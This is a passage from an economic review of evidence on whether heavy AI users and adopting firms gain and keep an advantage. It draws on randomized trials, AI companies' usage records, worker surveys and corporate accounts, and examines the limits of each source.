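Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern in *Generative AI at work*, their study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. With an AI tool that suggested replies, workers resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers resolved 30 to 34 per cent more, because the tool in effect gave them experience they lacked, while the most experienced hardly improved. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which workers seldom met but for which the tool had enough training data.

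This was a staggered rollout, not a randomised trial. The company began introducing the tool in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and didn't have enough training places for everyone at once. Managers chose who went first and seem to have favoured the more productive workers. The researchers compared workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The two groups' productivity had followed similar trends before the rollout, which makes the comparison more credible, but managers may still have picked people who were about to improve anyway. The website AI Native Landscape concludes from the study that firms that give AI mainly to their most experienced staff are giving it to the people who gain least. If managers did favour productive workers, this company also started with the people who gain least.

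Cruces and colleagues review several randomised trials that had similar results. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied 444 professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those with access worked faster and produced better work, and those who had started out weaker gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, quality rose by about 43 per cent among consultants who had initially performed worse and by 17 per cent among those in the top half. Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 software developers and found that access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 per cent on average, and by more among the less experienced.

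### When people choose what to do with AI

According to *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, levelling requires people to have a well-defined task that AI can do well, and to actually use the AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without such a task. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a random group of them an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult over WhatsApp about anything they liked. The researchers then tracked the businesses' revenues and profits for five months.

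The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, detected no effect on average. But the AI assistant made the half of owners whose businesses had been weaker before the experiment do nearly 10 per cent worse, and it may have made the stronger half do over 15 per cent better. The evidence that the assistant affected the two halves differently is stronger than the evidence that the stronger half gained.

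The two halves asked for similar help and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Suppose the assistant suggests that a shopkeeper cut her prices, advertise, or stock a new product. Each suggestion may be sensible for some shop, but cutting prices could ruin hers if her margins are already thin. A successful owner is more likely to see this, which may be partly why she is successful. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may offer fewer suggestions that hurt the person who follows them.

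Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested whether firms with the same tools would do better if they knew more about where to use them. They worked with 515 high-growth start-ups from around the world in a ten-week programme. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

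The firms that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the other firms, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to acquire paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, while their demand for labour didn't change. One start-up without technical staff built an AI system to classify jobs, check compliance and price bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme.

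This is strong evidence for the second step as it applies to firms, because every firm had AI and those encouraged to use it more widely did better. But the gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a small number of firms account for much of the average. Young companies also start with little revenue, which makes it easier to double. *Mapping AI into Production* may also overstate the number of new uses. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the experiment, objects that the paper's count includes using AI to draft applications to start-up accelerators, which has little to do with how a firm runs its business.

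A gain at the 90th percentile means that the most successful firms in one group did better than the most successful firms in the other. Some of those firms may have started out weak, so the result also doesn't show that firms already ahead gained the most. Nor does it show that the lead would be hard to copy, because the two groups differed only in what they had learned from a set of case studies, which a consultant, a trade magazine or a former employee could pass on cheaply. A few more weeks of examples might close much of the gap if a few weeks can produce one this large.

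An experiment with students also suggests that the way people use AI matters when everyone has it. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), students on summer entrepreneurship courses worked through business scenarios with classmates simulated by AI. They then wrote better business plans than a randomly chosen comparison group that had standard AI tools. The researchers, who work for Google and the organisation that ran the courses, call the findings preliminary.

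### Experienced developers and AI agents

Software developers were among the first to hand long tasks to AI agents, but it has become hard to run experiments on the developers who use agents most. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI (margin of error 2 to 39 per cent), though they believed it had made them faster. The AI tools they used were from the first half of 2025 and are now badly out of date.

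METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. The margins of error for both estimates include no effect.

The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from taking part. Developers who ran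 several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. As METR acknowledged, the trial was probably missing the most active users of AI, whose productivity matters most to the strong claim.

Asking such people how much faster they work can't replace a controlled trial. In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that respondents typically thought AI had tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

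METR's newest experiment avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. A randomly chosen group used Anthropic's Fable 5, and the rest used its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This kind of gap could persist between people who can afford the best model and people who can't, but it closes when everyone switches to the newer model.

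Access to an agent can also bring no benefit. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day trial in which robotics developers in industry worked on realistic tasks. Those with the agent didn't complete more tasks, finish faster or produce software that worked better. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests had shown that an AI model could perform key steps of the same tasks. They attribute the result largely to the developers' inexperience with agents and to the difference between a clean test and real work. By the second day, the code written with the agent had partly caught up in quality and readability, though not in how well it worked. The results support the idea that practised users have an advantage, but suggest that beginners can quickly start to reduce it.

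*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found in non-experimental data that AI agents greatly increased developers' coding activity, but that much of this gain did not carry through to final output.

### Why open-ended work may widen the gap

In the Argentine experiment, the researchers had already done much of the difficult work by choosing the problem, collecting the relevant facts and telling participants which questions to answer. The assistant could do most of the remaining analysis and writing. The Kenyan business owners had to decide which problem to raise, whether the answer suited their business and whether to risk money on it. The AI gave them all similar advice, so the results depended more on each owner's judgment. This matches Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's distinction between prediction and judgment.

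AI's effect on the gap also depends on whether people who are weak at the tasks it takes over are also weak at the tasks that remain. Suppose one employee writes poorly but has good commercial sense, while another is poor at both. An AI that writes well solves the first employee's main problem, but the second still lacks commercial sense. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers (2026) in which the effect on inequality depends on how closely skill at one task correlates with skill at another, and on what AI can do. In that model, as AI improves, inequality can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

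The contrast between fixed and open-ended work fits the main experiments, but none of them tested it directly. The Argentine and Kenyan studies also differ in the AI model, the length of the experiment and the measure of success (a grader's score in one, income from customers in the other). *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), which reports a randomised trial of AI design tools, notes that the setting, the tool and the design of an experiment strongly affect the measured gains. Roldan (2024) found a counterexample in a university debating competition, where stronger debaters gained more from AI even though debating is far more structured than running a business. A proper test would randomly give some people a defined problem and let others choose their own, with the same AI and measure of success.

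If the contrast holds, agents could widen the gap between users as they take over more of the well-defined work and leave people to choose what is worth doing. They could also narrow the gap by getting better at choosing what is worth doing. For example, an assistant that knew a shop's accounts might have warned its owner not to cut her prices.

### Unequal access, pay and competition

The Argentine results can also be used to estimate the effect of unequal access. If only the better educated had AI, they would lead by 1.38 standard deviations, up from 0.55 without AI. If only the less educated had it, they would lead by 0.69. Before the experiment, 77 per cent of the better educated and 68 per cent of the less educated had used AI. If those shares of each group had the assistant and gained as much as their group did in the experiment, the gap would still shrink, to about 0.35. AI would widen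 the gap only if the better educated were more than about 1.5 times as likely to have it as the less educated. Access may differ more between other groups. Among American public companies, for example, *How Organizations Use AI* finds that the customers for OpenAI's main business product are larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than other firms.

We can't infer anything about wages from these calculations, and the experiment's payment rule shows why. Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against people with the same education level and the same access to AI, then divided them into three equal tiers. The top third received a gift card worth about $18, the middle third half as much, and the bottom third nothing. Access to AI raised scores by roughly a standard deviation but didn't raise average pay, because each participant's rivals had improved too. The labour market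 is less strict, but rivals' gains also limit pay there, as in the example of the accountants.

Some of the start-ups that studied the cases may have won customers who would otherwise have gone to their competitors. If those competitors had studied the same cases, each firm might have gained less. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether a lead will keep growing. Researchers could directly estimate how quickly the other start-ups catch up by giving them the same case studies a year later and measuring how long they take to reach the same level.

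## Usage records and worker surveys: how unequal AI use is

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to use AI. The first step of the strong claim is that some use it much more than others, and AI companies report large gaps in use between their customers. It is much harder to tell from their records whether the heaviest users get more done or stay ahead.

### The gap between companies

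Every month OpenAI ranks its large business customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and compares them with "typical firms", which rank between the 45th and 55th percentiles. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, frontier firms produced 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. By industry, the ratio ranged from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology.

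An earlier edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, showed the gap growing much more slowly, from 2 times in April 2025 to 3.5 times a year later. But it defined a frontier firm as one at the 95th percentile and counted tokens per worker instead of per active user, so the two editions' figures don't form a single series.

The change of definition could matter a lot. A firm at the 95th percentile is in the middle of the top tenth, so a few extreme customers above it don't affect the figure, but they could greatly raise an average over the whole top tenth. Suppose that, of the ten heaviest users among a hundred firms, eight use between 3 and 5 times as many tokens as a typical firm, one uses 10 times as many and one uses 40 times. The firm in the middle of the ten might then be at 3.5 times, while the average for all ten is about 8. The change can't explain the rise between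 January and June, when the definition stayed the same, but that rise could be explained by a handful of firms that began running agents around the clock.

Each month, OpenAI also selects a new set of frontier firms using the same measure on which it then compares them with other firms. An insurer that sets agents to rewrite its old software in June might join the top tenth that month, then fall back to the middle in July when a retailer with a similar project takes its place. If firms kept trading places like this, the gap would look large every month even though no firm stayed ahead. To test whether leads last, OpenAI would have to follow January's top tenth and see how many of those firms were still there in June.

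### People who use agents and people who don't

Individuals also differ widely in how much they use AI, even when they pay the same price. In its report on the capability overhang, OpenAI found that a user at the 95th percentile on the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan used 7 times as much reasoning computation as the median user. Reasoning computation is the work a model does on a problem before it answers. The heavy users also used almost 3 times as much per message, so they seem to have asked harder questions as well as more of them.

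This comparison leaves out many of the heaviest users, who buy more expensive plans or work mainly in other tools. On average, OpenAI employees used 15 times as much reasoning computation in ChatGPT as the typical subscriber. The subscribers it includes from poorer countries are also not typical of people there. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest national averages, perhaps because few people there would pay $20 a month unless they used AI a lot.

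Much of the inequality in AI use comes from agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and other office work, with the use of ChatGPT over the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

| Type of account | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
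| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

In organisations, the 17.3 per cent of users who used Codex produced at least 63.3 per cent of the tokens. From these figures, we calculate that the average Codex user produced at least 8 times as many tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. On personal accounts, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 19.

A firm where everybody uses agents could thus produce about 8 times as many tokens per person as a firm where nobody does. That is close to the gap between frontier and typical firms in June, so the gap may largely reflect differences in how many people at each firm use agents.

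AI use also differs among people in the same occupation. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer in an organisation produced 26.8 per cent of their tokens with Codex, but that Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 per cent. In both occupations, a minority who had handed work to agents produced far more tokens than their colleagues.

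The range is even wider inside OpenAI, where staff can use as much AI as they like. On 11 June, the median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of Codex users in organisations never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied.

### Why tokens are not output

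Agents use more tokens than chatbots by design. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a clause in a contract gets back a few sentences and pastes them in herself. An agent given the same job may plan its work, write commands to open and edit the file, check the result and report what it did. The resulting clause is the same, but the agent uses many more tokens. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes, in explaining its own figures, that agents typically generate more output because they carry out longer tasks.

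Token use is a rough guide to the value of work across occupations. Anthropic sorted work conversations with its Claude models by the occupation that normally does the task, then compared token use with pay in that occupation. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many. A pharmacist's question about two drugs may need only a short answer, even when a lot depends on getting it right.

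The strong claim depends on how much extra output the extra tokens produce. Suppose, for illustration, that output rises with tokens to the power 0.1. A firm with 8.3 times as many tokens per user would then produce 24 per cent more (8.3^0.1 = 1.24). The token gap roughly tripled between January and June, but the output gap would have grown only from 10 to 24 per cent. If the power were 0.5, the firm would produce nearly three times as much. OpenAI's records do not measure output, so they cannot be used to estimate the power.

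The figure may be low, because people probably give AI the most useful tasks first and because firms that count tokens when judging staff encourage them to waste some. But returns could rise once AI does nearly the whole job, as Amdahl's law implies.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives some support to the idea that deeper use helps. Workers saved time on 37 per cent of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53 per cent of those in which it did most or all of it. About one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before, however much of it the AI did. Epoch AI warns that people may hand over more of a task when they are trying to save time, or when AI is good at it.

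### Do experienced users get better results?

If practice makes people better at using AI, early users could extend their lead, as Sidley argues. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looks for this effect of practice in conversations with Claude from one week in February. It compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. But these users also used Claude more for work and less for personal questions, and their requests took more education to understand. If Claude is better at analysing a company's accounts than at planning a party, people who ask about accounts will have more success without being more skilled.

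The researchers therefore compared experienced and newer users within narrow categories of request, such as corporate financial analysis, and the difference fell to about 3 points. When they also accounted for users' Claude model and country, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal purposes, the difference rose slightly, to about 4 points.

The comparison within tasks removes the simplest selection effect, but it relies on Claude's own judgement of whether each conversation succeeded. Anthropic (2026) introduced this method, in which Claude answers a set of questions about anonymised transcripts, in its January report. Claude can see whether a user seemed satisfied with a financial model, but not whether a client found an error in it a week later. Users who write clearly may also leave transcripts that look more successful.

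Early adopters may have been better at this kind of work from the start. The data also don't include people who signed up, got poor results and left. Suppose that half of all new users succeed 75 per cent of the time, the other half succeed 55 per cent of the time, and nobody improves. The average for new users is 65 per cent. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the average among those who remain is 68 per cent. Experience would then appear to add about 3 percentage points.

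To separate these effects from learning, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from signup, including those who quit, and compare them with newcomers using the same models. The study also measures how long people have had an account, not how much they use it, so someone who signed up a year ago counts as experienced even if they use it only once a month.

Even if practice explains the whole difference, 4 points is a modest advantage. Someone whose success rate rises from 65 to 69 per cent needs about 6 per cent fewer attempts for the same number of good results. The advantage could matter more in a long job where every step must succeed. If a job had ten steps with those success rates and users couldn't repeat any of them, an experienced user would finish it about 1.8 times as often as a less experienced one.

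### Are lighter users catching up?

Claude use is becoming more even across US states. Anthropic reports that the five heaviest-using states' share of use, adjusted for each state's working-age population, fell from 30 to 24 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. But the states are converging more slowly than before. Anthropic now estimates that they would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

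Use became more unequal between countries, where the 20 with the highest use per person increased their share of Claude use from 45 to 48 per cent. The contrast with American states resembles the difference between the two catch-up models. States close a gap more easily because they share a language, a currency and many employers, while being far behind may itself slow down countries that lack the income or infrastructure to use AI. But the figures cover only Claude, and people in a country that appears to be falling behind may be using a competitor's model.

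Late adopters can catch up much faster within a single company. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI use through Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. By early April the late adopters were producing about 20 per cent of their tokens with Codex, and within another month about 75 per cent. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI was holding training sessions and collecting regular feedback at the time. Few other employers have such good access to AI or staff who know so much about it, so this pace is closer to an upper limit than to the norm.

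The late adopters had come to use the same kind of tool as the early adopters, but they still used it less. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median legal employee's monthly output tokens rose 13-fold, while the median researcher's rose more than 50-fold. The ratio of researchers' output tokens to legal staff's therefore almost quadrupled while both groups were switching to agents. A survey that measured only whether people used an agent would have shown the gap as closed.

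### Who saves time at work

Surveys, which also cover people who use no AI, disagree about how common regular use is. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two other organisations in which 28 per cent of US employees said they used AI at least weekly. SurveyMonkey (2026) reported that three in ten workers used it every day. Daily users are also weekly users, so the two figures can't both be right for the same population at the same time. Differences in sampling, timing and wording probably account for much of the disagreement.

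For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, asked which they did regularly, and then asked which of those they used AI for. They describe use as widespread but shallow. People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use AI for them.

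"Shallow" here refers to how many people use AI for a task, not how much each of them uses it. The result shows that people with very similar work make different choices about using AI. An analyst who doesn't use AI to interpret data probably has a colleague who does. If using it helps, the colleague may be more productive, but the analyst also has someone nearby to copy.

Bick and colleagues also found a weakness in chat records. The software that sorts conversations into tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it puts a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing an article in the same category. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations fall into one such category, but only 2.4 per cent of workers have occupations whose official descriptions include that task. Anthropic's comparison of experienced and newer users could have the same problem, though its narrower request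 categories should reduce it.

The largest survey of time saved by AI is by Northeastern University. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. Of these, 45 per cent used AI for work at least once a month, and 33 per cent said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 per cent who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

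That sounds extremely unequal partly because two thirds of workers did not report saving at least an hour. The 9 per cent make up more than a quarter of those who did. Lazer and colleagues also valued each hour by household income, and on that basis the top 10 per cent of workers held 68 per cent of the total. This is only a rough measure of what a worker's hour is worth, because household income includes what other family members earn.

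The time savings follow existing inequalities. Of workers with a graduate degree, 59 per cent saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20 per cent of those who had only finished high school. The figures were 54 per cent in households earning $100,000 or more and 19 per cent in those earning under $50,000. Men were also more likely to save time: 38 per cent did, compared with 27 per cent of women.

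Most of the education gap comes from adoption. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74 per cent used AI at least monthly, against 30 per cent of high school graduates. Among users, about 80 per cent of those with a graduate degree and 67 per cent of high school graduates saved an hour or more. If 74 per cent of high school graduates used AI and the same share of users benefited as now, 49 per cent of all high school graduates would save an hour or more, which would close about three quarters of the gap. This is probably too optimistic, because many non-users have jobs in which AI can do little, such as cleaning hotel rooms or laying bricks.

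Training may also help. About a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer. Of those trained, 83 per cent saved time, compared with 67 per cent of users without it. Training may not explain the whole difference, because employers may choose to train the people whose work suits AI best.

The survey may overcount people who save many hours with AI. Respondents came from online panels, not a random sample of the population. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but people who answer online surveys may still use AI more than others of the same age and education. Respondents also had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and the experienced developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A few large overestimates can add many hours to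 the top of the distribution.

Official figures suggest smaller savings than the Northeastern survey, in which about a fifth of people who used AI at least monthly reported saving eight hours a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers only people who had used AI in the past week, so they should save more. Yet 56 per cent said it had saved them two hours or less, and only 15 per cent chose a category above three to four hours. Hours saved are probably very unequal in both surveys, but the top 9 per cent may account for a smaller share of the total than Northeastern estimated.

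### Why juniors send more messages and seniors save more time

Inside companies that have adopted AI, junior staff seem to be the heavy users. *How Organizations Use AI* examines 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted ChatGPT's main business version. Early-career workers sent eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm. *From assistance to execution* reports that they sent 13 more a week than executives. But in the Northeastern survey, time savings rose steeply with seniority, and workers under 25 were less likely to save time than those aged 25 to 44.

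Both can be true because the message counts include only people who used ChatGPT that week. OpenAI doesn't know how many people each firm employs in each role, so it can't calculate what share of juniors use ChatGPT. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and 20 managers. If 20 juniors send 30 messages each and 16 managers send 20 each, juniors who use ChatGPT send more per person than managers who do. But when non-users are included, the average is 6 messages per junior and 16 per manager.

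The two sources also cover different employers. The companies in OpenAI's records have all bought an AI service and tend to be large. The Northeastern survey includes young people who work in restaurants and shops, and only 20 per cent of workers in hospitality and service jobs said AI saved them an hour a week. A junior analyst at a bank may use AI more than her director, even if most people her age hardly use it at work.

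The number of messages is also a poor measure of time saved. A trainee might send ten short questions about a spreadsheet, while a director sends one request for a report that would have taken an afternoon. Junior workers may also have more tasks that suit AI. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, the share of their tasks that people said AI could do was about 10 percentage points higher among those in their first year of work than among those with at least 15 years' experience. The experienced workers more often said their work depended on managing people or building trust.

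Senior workers may have more freedom to use AI as they like. Bick and colleagues found that workers in some occupations use AI more than their tasks would predict, and that these occupations tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. Clerical workers use it less than predicted, possibly because of compliance and data privacy rules. If autonomy explains the difference, the people best placed to profit from AI already had some power at work, regardless of who uses it most.

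### Who keeps the saved time

Workers benefit from the time AI saves them only if their employer doesn't fill it with more work. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more of them since AI became available. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 per cent said yes, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people did.

This is what we would expect inside a firm from the accountants' example. If one employee quietly uses AI to finish a report by noon, her manager still thinks a report takes a day, and she can spend the afternoon as she likes. Once all her colleagues finish by noon too, the manager expects two reports a day, and the employer benefits from the time she saves. But employers that were already demanding may have pushed AI harder, in which case AI wouldn't be the only cause of the higher expectations.

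In other surveys, too, most of the saved time goes back into work. More than 80,000 people in eight countries, surveyed in 2025 and reported on by HR Dive, most commonly used the time for other tasks and projects. Among employers surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 65 per cent said that employees used it to deliver more or better work, 36 per cent to avoid overtime, and 30 per cent for breaks and personal tasks.

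Heavy users may even work longer. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis in which they spent up to 90 minutes more a day at work. People with too much to do may turn to AI because they are already working late, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened their day. Sidley's argument requires people to reinvest the time they save in learning the next tool, but these longer days mean that hours saved on particular tasks need not become free time.

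Extra work can still benefit workers if it leads to a raise or a promotion. The Claude users who most often handed whole tasks to it were the most likely to expect AI to improve their pay in the coming year. But Futurism reports that in an early study of 25,000 Danish workers, only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gains went into higher pay.

Managers say using AI has shortened their working day, but most ordinary workers don't say the same about theirs (Cawley, 2026). Managers may be better able to keep the time they save, because a manager who finishes early can often go home, while an employee who finishes early may get another task.

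## Company accounts and career records: whether heavy users pull ahead

If heavy users of AI keep what they gain from it, their profits or careers should eventually pull ahead of others'. Companies and people that use a lot of AI are more successful on average, but many of them were more successful before they started, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added.

### Adopters were already ahead

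*How Organizations Use AI*, by OpenAI staff and two academics whom the company paid, compares listed American companies that bought ChatGPT's main business version with those that didn't.

| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT customers | Other listed companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 11 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 7 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 16 |
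| Research spending | $113 million | $10 million | 11 |

Even within an industry, companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to be customers than the rest. Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to go on to adopt ChatGPT, as were those that had built up more research spending per employee by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

Adopters' later success is hard to attribute to AI because they may already have been improving faster than their rivals. Suppose a well-run retailer has raised its revenue per employee by 5 per cent a year for a decade, while a badly run rival has managed 1 per cent. If only the well-run firm buys AI in 2025, it will probably be further ahead by 2028 even if the AI has no effect. Comparing each firm with its own past can also mislead if a new chief executive buys AI in the same year that she closes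 the loss-making shops.

Larger companies were more likely to become customers, but those that did used ChatGPT less per employee than smaller customers did. The companies that generated the most output tokens per employee tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee than others of similar size in the same industry. We would see this pattern if the strong claim were true, but also if rich firms simply bought more AI.

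### What annual reports reveal

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how far large American companies have built AI into their operations. They used the companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2016 to 2025, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. They extracted the paragraphs containing terms such as "machine learning" from each report, and an AI model then scored the company from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the company describes no current AI use of its own, 3 means it has put AI into particular products or processes, and 5 means AI is deeply embedded in the business and central to its strategy and financial results.

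| Share of companies with a score of 5 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.8% |
| All other industries | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| All S&P 500 companies | 3.1% | 11.4% |

So deep adoption is still rare outside the technology industry. Even within it, the scores may not distinguish companies that use AI from companies that supply it. Amphenol, which makes connectors and cables, went from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, and the server maker Super Micro Computer went from 3 to 5. Both sell equipment to AI data centres, so AI could be central to their results through those sales. The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. Apple scored 1 in all ten years, although its phones have used machine learning for much of that time.

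Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies at once. Outside the technology sector, deep adoption made almost no difference to revenue per employee. The margin of error is about 7 per cent either way, so a modest gain is possible, but a very large one is unlikely for the typical deep adopter. Companies had about 4 per cent less revenue per employee when they were only exploring or piloting AI than when they reported no use of it.

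Revenue per employee is a better test of whether a firm keeps its gains than of whether AI raises output. A company can produce far more per worker and earn no more if prices fall, like the designer who doubles her output while the going rate halves. The result could mean that AI hasn't yet helped these companies much, or that it has raised their output and their customers are getting the benefit.

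The profit figures look more favourable to heavy users. Outside the technology sector, companies' profit margins were about 3 percentage points lower when they were piloting AI than when they reported not using it, but nearly 13 points higher when they had adopted it deeply. Among technology companies, deep adopters' margins were about 5 points higher. Economists call this dip and later rise a J-curve, and attribute it to firms paying to reorganise their work before they profit from it.

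The 13-point figure is much less reliable than it looks, because only 19 companies outside technology had reached that stage. The small sample also made the result for stock-market value misleading. Deep adopters' value relative to assets appeared to be 23 per cent lower, but much of the apparent fall came from Align Technology, which makes dental aligners and had lost demand, and the payroll company Paycom, whose growth had slowed. A few companies with unusually good years could have inflated the profit estimate in the same way. Yu and colleagues warn that causation may run backwards here too, because the companies that expect to benefit most may adopt AI most aggressively.

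*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found a J-curve in Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, with industrial AI reducing productivity and profitability at first and bringing gains later. If today's AI works the same way, some of the companies with disappointing accounts in 2025 may be about to pull ahead. An initial loss would also slow imitation, because a laggard would have to accept a bad year or two before catching up. But late adopters may lose less than the pioneers did if they can buy a system that already works and hire people who know how to install it.

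### What executives report

Company accounts combine the effects of AI with those of everything else, so some researchers ask executives to estimate AI's contribution. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average estimate was a gain of 0.29 per cent.

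They expected more from the next three years, with an average gain of 1.4 per cent. Most still expected no effect, while 12 per cent expected AI to raise sales per employee by more than 5 per cent. In the British data, larger and better-paying firms expected bigger gains, so AI may widen some existing gaps between firms. But even if a firm gains 5 per cent over three years while its competitors gain nothing, a competitor could wipe out that advantage with a good new product.

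The survey describes ordinary firms better than exceptional ones. Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that doubled its sales per employee would count the same as one that raised them by 6 per cent. If one firm in a hundred had doubled them, the true average would be almost a percentage point higher than the reported one. The strong claim is about firms like that one, and it could be true even if AI had done nothing for the other 99. The executives surveyed were also mostly light users, who used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and only 7 per cent of executives used it for more than five hours.

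Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American finance executives for *AI, productivity, and work* and found somewhat larger effects. They calculated that AI had raised revenue per worker by about 0.6 per cent in 2025 and would raise it by 1.8 per cent in 2026, based on the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI. The figure was above 2 per cent in finance and highly skilled services.

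When Baslandze and colleagues asked directly about productivity, the executives reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers suggest that some improvements take time to produce revenue and that revenue may not capture better quality. Price competition could also pass part of the gain to customers. Or the executives may have been too optimistic, like the developers in METR's first trial.

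Most of the reported gains came from better products and reaching customers more effectively, and fewer came from cutting costs. Some of those customers presumably came from competitors, so part of the gain may disappear once competitors use AI too.

Competitors can usually buy the same tools. More than half of the AI spending in Baslandze's survey went on subscriptions, services and training, and much less on hardware or software that firms developed themselves. Renting makes it cheap for laggards to start, but every user then pays an AI supplier, whether or not the user gains from it.

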